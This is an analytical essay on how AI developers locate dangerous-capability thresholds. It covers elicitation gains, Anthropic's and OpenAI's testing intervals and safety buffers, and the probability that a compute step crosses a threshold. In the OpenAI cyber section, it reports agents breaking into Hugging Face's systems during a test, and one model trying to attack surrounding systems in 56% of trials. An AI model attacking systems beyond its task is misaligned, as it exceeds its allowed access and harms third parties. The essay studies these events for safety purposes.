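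Part of the difficulty was how the threshold was defined. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. Anthropic set a numerical test for replication, a 50% success rate across a list of tasks, but gave no number for misuse, so two careful assessors could easily disagree about the same model. The threshold could also move, since Anthropic noted that better defences against biological or cyber attacks might bring an unchanged model back down from ASL-3 to ASL-2.

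Anthropic's October 2024 version was more specific. The threshold for weapons was now the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. This makes it much clearer whom to recruit for a trial and what to ask them to do, but not how much help is significant. Anthropic set no threshold for cyber attacks at that stage because it considered both the level and the necessary safeguards unclear.

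Under the 2024 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. This rule makes the developer respond at the low end of the range where the threshold might lie, but it doesn't make the threshold easier to locate.

### What users can add to a finished model

The amount of training compute at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on what people do with the model after training. Better prompts, tools and a little extra training can bring out abilities that a plain test would miss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures these improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount.

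Researchers measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the improvement, then estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′ / C. For example, developers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

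Here are some of their other results:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| An agent that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80× |
| Generating 100 answers and submitting the one that a second model rates highest | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
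| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text, then taking the most common of many answers | More than 6 on two science benchmarks, more than 2,000 on two in mathematics | About 10% | More than 16× in science, 64× in mathematics |
| Training to follow instructions, from human examples and preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | 1× |

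Most of the techniques gained more than a factor of 5, and many gained more than 20, usually for less than 1% of the original training compute. But the gains were often narrow, as the last row shows, whereas extra training compute tends to help with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other people's papers. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the data show only that an improved small model beat a particular larger one. The researchers had little confidence in any single figure but more in the overall picture. They also didn't know how the gains would change with larger models, or how large the gains would be from combining several techniques.

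If a plain model would become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP, a 5- to 20-fold gain from better techniques might lower that threshold to 2 × 10²⁶ or even 5 × 10²⁵. Techniques that testers haven't tried can only lower the compute at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3 allowed for some of this by counting whatever a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% as much as its training. But by the estimates above, work within that limit can improve a model a great deal, and how much depends on which techniques the testers know.

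More recent estimates are less systematic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says such techniques typically improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by about 5, while using less than 1% of that compute. This figure comes from a review of the same kind of techniques, not from a new measurement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after training are equivalent to a further tripling of training compute each year. If these improvements also applied to models already in use, after two years a model could perform as if it had been trained with nine times the compute. Anthropic's 2024 policy tracked such improvements in months of calendar time because the company had no better metric.

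Results from 2026 suggest that elicitation still matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's additions, a difference of about 600-fold in the odds of success. That difference can't be converted into training compute, and the benchmark tests puzzle-solving rather than weapons development, but a tester who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

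Users can also get more ability from reasoning models by letting them work longer on each problem. This makes improvements after training "much more scalable", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rated one developer's account of such improvements at only 25%. A 200-fold increase in the cost of each answer would be ruinous for a company serving millions of customers, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once may find it cheap, because one person's use would still cost very little compared with training the model. A determined user can therefore reach a dangerous capability with a model trained on less compute than an ordinary user would need, and testers have to guess how much the determined user will spend.

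### Anthropic's biological threshold

Anthropic's releases after its 2023 policy show how far off its guess about the next generation was. It released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and in October all of its models were still under ASL-2. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025 it applied them to that model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was past the threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

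So an intermediate model gave about three months' warning, and the new safeguards were in place at launch. Anthropic was responding to test results rather than to an attack. It probably helped that the last increase in compute was small. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Opus 4 took 4.4 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or five to six times as much effective compute. If Anthropic had gone straight from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4, effective compute would have increased about 20- to 35-fold, with no Claude 3.7 Sonnet to learn from.

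Even in hindsight, we know only a lower bound for the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with perhaps 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was apparently below it. Opus 4, trained with perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁶, may have been above or below it, so it doesn't give us an upper bound. A company that takes precautions as soon as it can't rule out danger is safer, but it doesn't learn exactly where the danger begins.

Twenty months passed between the 2023 policy and the precautionary safeguards. If Anthropic's effective compute grew 10 to 15 times a year, it grew roughly 50 to 90 times over that period. In September 2023, the company would therefore have needed a range of compute nearly two orders of magnitude wide to cover both its worry about the next generation and what actually happened. This is only one case, and Anthropic changed the definition partway through, but it suggests that uncertainty about a single hazard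 can be large even when experts have a closely related model to test, though far smaller than the uncertainty about transformative AI.

### A simulated attack on a network

Cyber abilities are easier to measure than biological ones, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

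A tester who counted only complete attacks could easily have seen a sudden jump here. The number of steps suggests something more gradual. Suppose that a model has the same chance q of succeeding at each step, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is then q³², and the average number of steps completed is

q × (1 − q³²) / (1 − q)

A model that averages 16 steps would have a q, or success rate per step, of about 95.3% and would finish about 21% of its attempts. To finish 30%, it would need a q of about 96.3%, which is one percentage point higher. On these assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps is already close to completing attacks regularly.

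The steps of a real attack vary more in difficulty. If step 17 stopped a model every time, the model could also average 16 steps without ever finishing, and its average would be little help in predicting when a successor would get past that step. Testers would need to look at where the attempts fail. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, Opus 4.6's partial success was a useful warning, and it came from a simulation, where ignoring it would have harmed no one.

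### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a High and a Critical level for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. Both require judgement about how well protected the targets must be, and the first also requires judgement about how many systems count as "many".

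On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity, a first for its models. It later released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and also rated Sol High. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not among those agents, so the break-in apparently came from a system that OpenAI rated no higher than High.

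On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after only a few days of internal evaluations. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company also planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

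On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it discovered and used two zero-day flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

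OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. If its effective compute grew 10 to 15 times a year, it increased only about four- to fivefold in that time, slightly more than the usual step between models six months apart. The true gap between the two levels could be even smaller, since OpenAI called the first model High only as a precaution. A developer that trained its models a year apart could plausibly have gone from below High to Critical from one model to the next.

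The earlier models gave a general warning. OpenAI had seen its models reach High and had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch. But it didn't suspect that Astra in particular was Critical until it tested Astra, which was already in internal use. The testing was early enough for the public release but too late for some of the internal work.

The warning didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been treating its models as High in cybersecurity for five months, but had designed its release safeguards mainly against misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's internal monitoring didn't cover every training run and test in which models used tools. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack.

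OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing the hardest ExploitGym tasks would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions. Astra never did, although it was much better at hacking. Ranking the two models by cyber ability would have put them in the wrong order for this danger.

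## What step size and uncertainty together imply

If a developer knows the size of its next compute step and has even rough odds for where a dangerous threshold lies, it can calculate the chance that its next model will cross that threshold. The calculation is simple, but the odds are guesses, so the inputs in the following examples are illustrative.

### The chance that the next model crosses

Let x be the base-ten logarithm of the current model's training compute (preferably effective compute), so that x is 26 for a model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Let s be the step to the next model on the same scale, which is 1 for a tenfold step, about 0.6 for a fourfold step and 0.3 for a doubling. F is the cumulative distribution of the threshold, meaning that F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below x. If the current model hasn't crossed the threshold, the chance that the next one will is

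P = [F(x + s) − F(x)] / [1 − F(x)]

The top line is the probability that the threshold lies between the two models, and the bottom line is the probability that it lies beyond the current model.

Suppose the threshold lies somewhere in the next two orders of magnitude of training compute, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The probability P that a step of s orders of magnitude crosses the threshold is then s / 2. A tenfold step has a 50% chance of crossing it, a fourfold step 30% and a doubling 15%.

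A normal distribution in log compute avoids the abrupt ends of an even spread. If its median is one order of magnitude above the current model's compute and its standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, about 8% of the distribution lies below the current model's compute. The formula removes that part because the model turned out to be safe. For a tenfold step, P is then (0.5 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or 46%.

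| Step | Chance of crossing, even spread | Chance of crossing, normal | Average overshoot, even spread | Average overshoot, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 50% | 46% | 3.2× | 2.6× |
| 4× | 30% | 23% | 2× | 1.8× |
| 2× | 15% | 9% | 1.4× | 1.4× |

Climate economists use the same formula for tipping points. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) treats the unknown temperature threshold as equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and an upper bound, which is 4.27°C of warming in the main case. The chance of crossing the threshold in any period is that period's warming divided by the distance left to the upper bound. As the world warms without crossing the threshold, that distance shrinks, so the same amount of further warming becomes riskier.

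The same thing happens with compute. Under the even spread, the first doubling has a 15% chance of crossing. If it proves safe, the second has an 18% chance, the third 22% and the fourth 27%. People tend to find a run of safe models reassuring, but a developer that still believes the threshold lies within the original range should become more nervous with each one. (It could also decide that it had put the upper end of the range too low.)

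### Covering the same distance in smaller steps

A doubling is less likely to cross the threshold than a tenfold step, 15% against 50%, because it increases compute by less. A developer that reaches a tenfold increase through three doublings and a step of 1.25× faces the same total risk as one that takes a single tenfold step. With the even spread, its chances of staying below the threshold at each step are 85%, 82%, 78% and 91%, which multiply to 50%.

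A developer that will scale to ten times its current compute whatever its tests show is just as likely to cross the threshold in small steps as in one big one. This is true for any distribution F of the threshold. The chance of completing one step without crossing the threshold is [1 − F(x + s)] / [1 − F(x)]. When the chances for successive steps are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the total depends only on the start and end points.

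Smaller steps will probably reduce overshoot, which is how far past the threshold a model already is when someone first tests it. With the even spread, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within the step that crosses it, so the average overshoot is half the step on a logarithmic scale. That is a factor of 3.2 for a tenfold step, 2 for a fourfold step and 1.4 for a doubling. The averages are slightly lower for the normal distribution because its curve is still rising, so the threshold is more likely to lie late in the step.

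Overshoot matters because a model barely past the threshold may succeed only occasionally, or only for skilled users. With the even spread, the first model to cross the threshold has more than three times the necessary compute in 52% of cases if each step multiplies compute by ten, 21% if by four, and none if by two.

Small steps also give the developer more chances to learn something and stop. In *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the modelled policymaker learns about a climate threshold by observing how the system responds in each period. How much a developer would gain depends on how early the warning signs appear.

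Suppose a test flags every model within a factor of three of the threshold, and the developer always stops when it does. A developer that doubles its compute each time can't jump over this warning zone. Over the whole two orders of magnitude, a developer taking fourfold steps would cross the threshold without warning 19% of the time, and one taking tenfold steps 52% of the time. If the warning zone is only a factor of 1.5 wide, even the doubling developer would cross without warning about 38% of the time. Much of the disagreement between people who expect near-threshold systems to give warning and those who expect a sudden jump is about how wide this zone is.

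### Test error measured in compute

The alarm in that example never failed, but real tests make errors. To compare an error with the size of a step, it has to be in the same units:

error in orders of magnitude = error in score / points gained per tenfold increase in compute

If a score rises 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the test is off by 5 points, the error is equivalent to a third of an order of magnitude of compute, or a factor of about 2.2. A model that scores just below the alarm level could be as capable as one with 2.2 times the compute.

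A slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute is about right for at least one broad index. OpenAI gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is 13 to 15 points per tenfold increase if OpenAI's effective compute grew 10 to 15 times a year. The interval around GPT-5 Pro's score was a little over two points either way, equivalent to a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 in compute.

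Tests of a single hazard are often much noisier. For example, ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack left Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate uncertain by around 30 percentage points either way. Even if the success rate rose by 60 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that uncertainty would correspond to a threefold error in compute.

The curve of score against compute also flattens near 0% and 100%, where the same error in points corresponds to a larger error in compute. If the score rises by only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 5-point error in the score corresponds to a tenfold error in compute. A test is therefore most useful if models near the alarm level score in the middle of the range. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends tests that capture gradual improvement, for example by setting milestones within a task,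 over tests that a model either passes or fails.

If the score rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a doubling adds only 4.5 points, less than the 5-point error. Testing after every doubling can still help if the errors differ from test to test. By combining four tests with independent errors, and adjusting for the growth in score between them, a developer could reduce the typical error from 5 points to 2.5. In terms of compute, that would reduce the error from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.5.

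However, a developer that fails to elicit a model's full capabilities in one test tends to repeat the failure in others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites researchers who raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, by up to 20 times with techniques such as giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. A developer that tested four models without those techniques would underestimate all four for the same reason. If each test has an independent error of 2.2× and all the tests share an error of 2×, the typical total error is 2.8× for one test and 2.2× for four. Running more tests cannot reduce it below 2×.

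Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, build this kind of repetition into a mathematical model of testing. They rank tests by the severity of the danger that each can detect, and assume that an unchanged test gives the same result when repeated. When a more capable system arrives, only the tests for newly reached levels of danger add information. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance that they have detected a crossing by the time a system is a distance d past the threshold is

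1 − e^(−kd)

Their estimate of the danger lags behind the true level by about 1/k.

In one illustration by Bova and colleagues, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. One set of tests detected the crossing after an average of 1.5 points of further progress, and a set four times as sensitive detected it after 0.5. They then made both sets much less sensitive above level 6, as could happen if evaluators couldn't afford to design harder tests. The less sensitive set then missed the crossing altogether 40% of the time, up from just under 10%.

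These tests can detect a crossing only after it has happened, because the model leaves out false alarms. A developer that wants advance warning has to set its alarm at a lower level.

### How large a safety buffer has to be

The safety buffer is the gap, in effective compute, between the level that raises the alarm and the threshold itself. Suppose a model has just passed its tests, with a score slightly below the alarm level. The model may really be more capable than its score suggests, by a factor E, the test error. Effective compute then grows by a factor I, the evaluation interval, before the next round of tests begins. If training continues while those tests run, it grows by a further factor D. By the time the developer sees the results, the model could be I × D × E times past the alarm level. For it to be still below the threshold, the buffer B has to satisfy

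B ≥ I × D × E

If the interval between tests is fourfold, and training during the tests and test error add factors of 1.3 and 2.2, the buffer has to be at least 11-fold, the product of the three. With a twofold interval, it has to be about sixfold. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval, which left only a factor of 1.5 to cover both training during the tests and test error.

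Even the 11-fold buffer may be too small, because a test will sometimes be off by more than its typical error. If 2.2× is one standard deviation of a normal distribution in log compute, a test will underestimate the model by more than that about one time in six. Allowing for two standard deviations raises E to 4.6 and the buffer to 24-fold.

How much D adds depends on when the tests start. In a run at a steady pace, compute grows in proportion to time. If tests take 14 days and the developer starts them on day 50, the model will have 1.28 times as much compute when the results arrive as it had when they began. If they start on day 10, it will have 2.4 times as much. Pausing the run during the tests removes this factor but leaves many expensive chips idle.

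E is the hardest of the three to limit, because any limit must allow for techniques nobody has invented yet. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that even GPT-2 is difficult to rule out completely. It is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and manages its work) might someday make it dangerous. The paper concludes that developers who claim a model is incapable of serious harm must show a large margin of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds no clear point at which testers have done enough elicitation. Testers could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of time.

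In practice, companies may account for only part of the rule. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, sets alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next assessment, which covers I. If models improve faster than the buffer allows, the developer may test more often or move the alert threshold. The paper scored the framework 10% on testing frequency because the framework didn't explain how large the buffer was or what determined how often the developer ran the tests.

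### Converting steps into months

If compute grows by a factor g each year, an increase by a factor k takes

12 × log k / log g months

| Increase | At 4.5× a year | At 9× a year | At 15× a year | At 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.5 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 4× | 11 months | 7.6 months | 6.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 10× | 18 months | 13 months | 10 months | 6.3 months |

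The 4.5× column is for physical compute, and uses the middle of the range of 4 to 5 times a year in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Across the interval of 4 to 6 times a year in Epoch AI's newer estimate, a fourfold increase takes 9 to 12 months. The 9× column is for effective compute, at the baseline rate in Anthropic's illustrative example, and the last column shows what would happen if that rate of progress doubled. (Epoch AI also found growth of about 9 times a year in the physical compute of notable language models from 2017 to 2024, but put this down to language models catching up with the rest of the field.)

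Some developers set their buffers in months instead of effective compute, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. If effective compute grows 9× a year, a six-month buffer is a factor of three. If the rate of progress then doubles, the same factor gives three months' notice.

With a 24-fold buffer and growth of 9× a year, the warning would come about 17 months before a model reached the threshold. That is a long time to restrict or delay models that are still safe, so developers have good reason to reduce the interval between tests, the training done during tests and the test error before enlarging the buffer.

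Calendar time also matters because danger can take a while to show. The formula for the crossing probability assumes that the developer knows its current model is below the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, argue that the equivalent assumption in economics fits most real cases badly. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, may already have passed the point that leads to catastrophic melting. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. This probability falls as time passes without incident, and is higher after a rapid recent rise than after the same rise long ago. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, reach a similar conclusion. Survival is good evidence that a risky quantity is below the tipping point if the quantity has been steady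 for a long time, but almost no evidence if it has recently risen sharply.

Suppose a developer has just taken a tenfold step with a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, and its tests can't tell whether it did. If the model is past the threshold, assume that each six months of use has a 50% chance of producing evidence of this. After a month with no such evidence, the probability that the model has crossed is still 47%. It falls to 33% after six months without evidence and 20% after a year. A developer that splits a year's growth into monthly releases therefore takes small steps, but has little time to learn from the use of one model before it releases the next.

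According to Liski and Salanié, the best response to a large legacy depends on whether acting now would reduce the damage. If it wouldn't, the best policy may be a fatalistic one of taking the benefits while they last. If it would, the best policy may be to pull back sharply, wait for the legacy to shrink, and later resume. A developer seems closer to the second case as long as it can still restrict or withdraw its model.

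### Guesswork in the distribution

All these probabilities depend on the distribution F, which nobody has measured. Lemoine and Traeger have the same problem with climate tipping points, where the governing probabilities are "rarely known with confidence", and they vary their upper bound from 3°C to 9°C. A critic could reasonably object that if F is made up, the probabilities calculated from it are too.

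One reply is that the relative risk of two step sizes depends much less on F than the risk of either step does. F never falls as compute rises, so a larger step is at least as likely to cross the threshold as a smaller one from the same starting point. If the threshold is about equally likely to be anywhere in the next order of magnitude, on a log scale, the chance of crossing it is roughly proportional to s. A doubling then has about 30% of the risk of a tenfold step, even if we don't know where the threshold is.

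The next table shows this for several distributions. The last three are sharply peaked, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, or a factor of about 1.26.

| Assumed distribution of the threshold | 10× step | 4× step | 2× step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the next two orders of magnitude | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Even over the next four | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| Normal, median one order ahead, standard deviation 0.7 | 46% | 23% | 9% |
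| Normal, median three orders ahead, standard deviation 2 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Constant risk per order of magnitude, median one order ahead | 50% | 34% | 19% |
| Sharp peak at 1.5× current compute | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Sharp peak at 3× | 100% | 89% | 4% |
| Sharp peak at 30× | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first five rows, the risk of a tenfold step varies from 10% to 50%, but a doubling always has about a fifth to two-fifths of that risk. The rows with sharp peaks don't follow this pattern. If the peak is at 3×, a fourfold step will almost certainly cross and a doubling almost certainly won't. If it is at 1.5× or 30×, choosing between these steps makes little or no difference.

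Smaller steps can also fail to reduce overshoot when the probability distribution for the threshold is sharply peaked. If the threshold is at exactly three times current compute, a developer that doubles compute twice and one that quadruples it in a single step both end up a third past the threshold. The developer that doubles still gets to examine an extra model, trained with two-thirds of the threshold compute.

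But F describes what the developer knows, so a sharp peak means the developer knows the threshold to within a few tens of percent. A critic who thinks the odds are guesswork can't also believe the developer knows that much. A developer that thinks there is a sharp peak but doesn't know where has to average over the possibilities. Giving equal weight to the three peaks in the table makes the risk 66% for a tenfold step, 63% for a fourfold step and 30% for a doubling. The advantage of doubling is smaller than the even spread suggests, but still substantial.

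The critic is right about the absolute numbers, since a developer deciding whether a tenfold step is acceptable could calculate a risk of 10% or 50% from equally defensible assumptions. This uncertainty doesn't automatically favour caution. When Lemoine and Traeger add an aversion to poorly known probabilities to their model, the best carbon tax rises slightly, but they show that in general this aversion can make the best policy stricter or looser. Guillouet and Martimort find that the best policy starts more cautiously if more of the probability lies on early thresholds, but where the probability lies is again a guess. The formula can help a developer choose between a doubling and a tenfold step, but to decide whether even the doubling is safe, the developer has to test the models it already has.

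## Testing intervals and safety buffers in company policies and law

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three AI developers each stated how much effective compute could grow between rounds of dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic chose a factor of four, OpenAI two and Google DeepMind six. By early 2026 all three had dropped these figures, and they now rely on calendar dates, forecasts and their own judgement of how capable a model is.

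### Anthropic's fourfold interval

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. Anthropic (2023) expected this to be hard because models "are trained in discrete sizes" and testing them partway through training takes effort. Thorough tests are also slow because they will probably require some fine-tuning. A company that intended to stop before a threshold could therefore discover that its model had already passed it.

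Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It would design the tests to trigger early, aiming for a safety buffer of 6×. If this worked, a model that triggered them would still be slightly below the threshold, and Anthropic would pause until it had the safeguards for the next level.

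Tests during training are essential to this plan. Suppose a developer triples effective compute with each new model and has just tested model A. Model B, at three times A's effective compute, doesn't trigger a test. Model C, at nine times, does, but if the developer waits until C is finished, the interval grows from fourfold to ninefold and exceeds the buffer. Testing C during training, when it reaches four times A's effective compute, keeps the interval at fourfold, provided that tests of an unfinished model can reveal its capabilities.

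A common objection to the fourfold interval is that a model like B, with three times the effective compute of the last one tested, could have significant new capabilities that no test has detected. A threefold increase is ordinary for a company that releases a model every six months. Anthropic could answer that the buffer covers this case, because if A was at least six times below the threshold, B is still at least two times below it. The three-month rule would probably have required a test of B as well. But the argument from the buffer depends entirely on the buffer really being sixfold.

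The sixfold buffer also had to cover any training that continued during the tests and errors in the tests themselves. Dividing it by the fourfold testing interval leaves a factor of 1.5 for both. In a run at a steady pace, two weeks of tests leave a factor of about 1.17 for test error if they start on day 50, and no margin if they start on day 28. On a broad index that rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a factor of 1.17 corresponds to about one point, while even the overall score of a well-tested model such as GPT-5 Pro is uncertain by about two points. Pausing the run during the tests would have left the whole factor of 1.5 for test error, or 2.6 points, but Anthropic wanted the buffer so that training could continue.

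It did expect to tighten the rule for more dangerous models, and suggested testing at every doubling, or using a larger buffer, for higher safety levels. With a sixfold buffer, testing at every doubling leaves a factor of 3 for everything else, twice as much as before, but requires about twice as many rounds of tests.

The policy also covered two ways the scheme could fail. If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights (the trained parameters), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. If the tests gave a warning too early, when the model was more than a factor of six below the threshold, Anthropic could write new tests and continue. To identify a warning as too early, it would have to know how far away the threshold was.

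### From a pass mark to a compute factor

Anthropic's clearest test was for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to gather resources and keep copies of itself running. It listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that would spread a language-model agent to poorly defended machines, and another was to add an administration page to a web framework. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the warning if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic said it chose the 50% mark to provide the safety buffer.

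Allowing ten tries makes the alarm quite sensitive. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its tries, its chance of passing a task is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%. Anthropic's reason for this leniency was that a model which succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved until it succeeds much more often. So the test does raise the alarm early. Whether it does so six times too early, measured in compute, is a separate matter:

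buffer = 10^[(score at the threshold − score at the alarm) / points gained per tenfold increase in compute]

Suppose a model at the real threshold would pass 90% of the tasks, 40 percentage points above the alarm. If scores rise 50 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the buffer is 6.3-fold, almost exactly the size Anthropic wanted. If they rise 100 points, the buffer is only 2.5-fold, and if they rise 25 points, it is 40-fold. The same pass mark can therefore give a buffer smaller than the testing interval or one large enough to delay safe models for a year or more.

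Anthropic gave no figure for the slope or for the score at the threshold. There may be no such score, because the tasks were deliberately simpler than real replication, and a model could pass all of them and still be some way short of it. The test was also coarse, because with five tasks the score moves 20 points at a time. If the score rises 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, each task corresponds to a factor of 2.5 in compute, which is more than the factor of 1.5 left over for error.

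Anthropic also tracked effective compute through general measures of capability, such as a model's loss on a test set, while the buffer depended on performance at dangerous tasks. If an ability such as hacking improved faster than expected from the model's test loss, the model could cross the buffer with less than a sixfold increase in effective compute.

A developer could still make the translation by running the same test on several models of known effective compute, fitting a curve to the scores and reading off the slope. It would need some models with middling scores and a good idea of how a model at the threshold would perform. In 2023, no one had either for autonomous replication, so the sixfold buffer is best understood as a target that Anthropic could not check.

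Anthropic largely conceded this after a year. Its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review that lists the ways the company had fallen short of its own rules. In one area of risk, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of a buffer, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered the danger minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

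The same review reports that some of the tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. But in results that Davidson and colleagues collected, each of these techniques improved performance on some benchmarks by more than a sixfold increase in training compute would have. Those benchmarks didn't measure dangerous abilities, and the gains may be smaller on tests that do. Still, if either gain had carried over in full, leaving out that technique would have used up the entire buffer.

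### The October 2024 revision

Anthropic kept the factor of four in the second version of its policy, but used it differently. Staff would first run quick automated tests in areas such as coding and science. If these showed that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a full assessment, Anthropic would carry out another. "Notably more capable" meant an improvement equivalent to at least a 4× increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated gains from fine-tuning and other elicitation. The official in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, a model that met neither condition needed no further testing, so the objection about a model at three times the effective compute still applied.

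The company had found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and left little time to improve their methods. It once finished a round three days late and believed the delay improved the results. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing wasn't mature enough for it to determine how large a buffer it needed.

In place of the buffer, Anthropic would have to argue that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. It would also informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing. These forecasts serve the same purpose as the buffer but don't commit Anthropic to a number. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge could limit the next increase to less than fourfold until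 stronger safeguards were in place. This is a sensible use of an interval because a model close to the threshold can't safely grow as much as one far below it.

In the same document, Anthropic estimated the pace of progress for a different purpose. It multiplied growth of 4.2 times a year in training compute by 2.8 for better algorithms and by an informal estimate of 3 for improvements after training, which gives about 35 times a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. The longer calendar interval therefore allowed effective compute to grow between full assessments by almost exactly as much as the buffer that Anthropic was abolishing.

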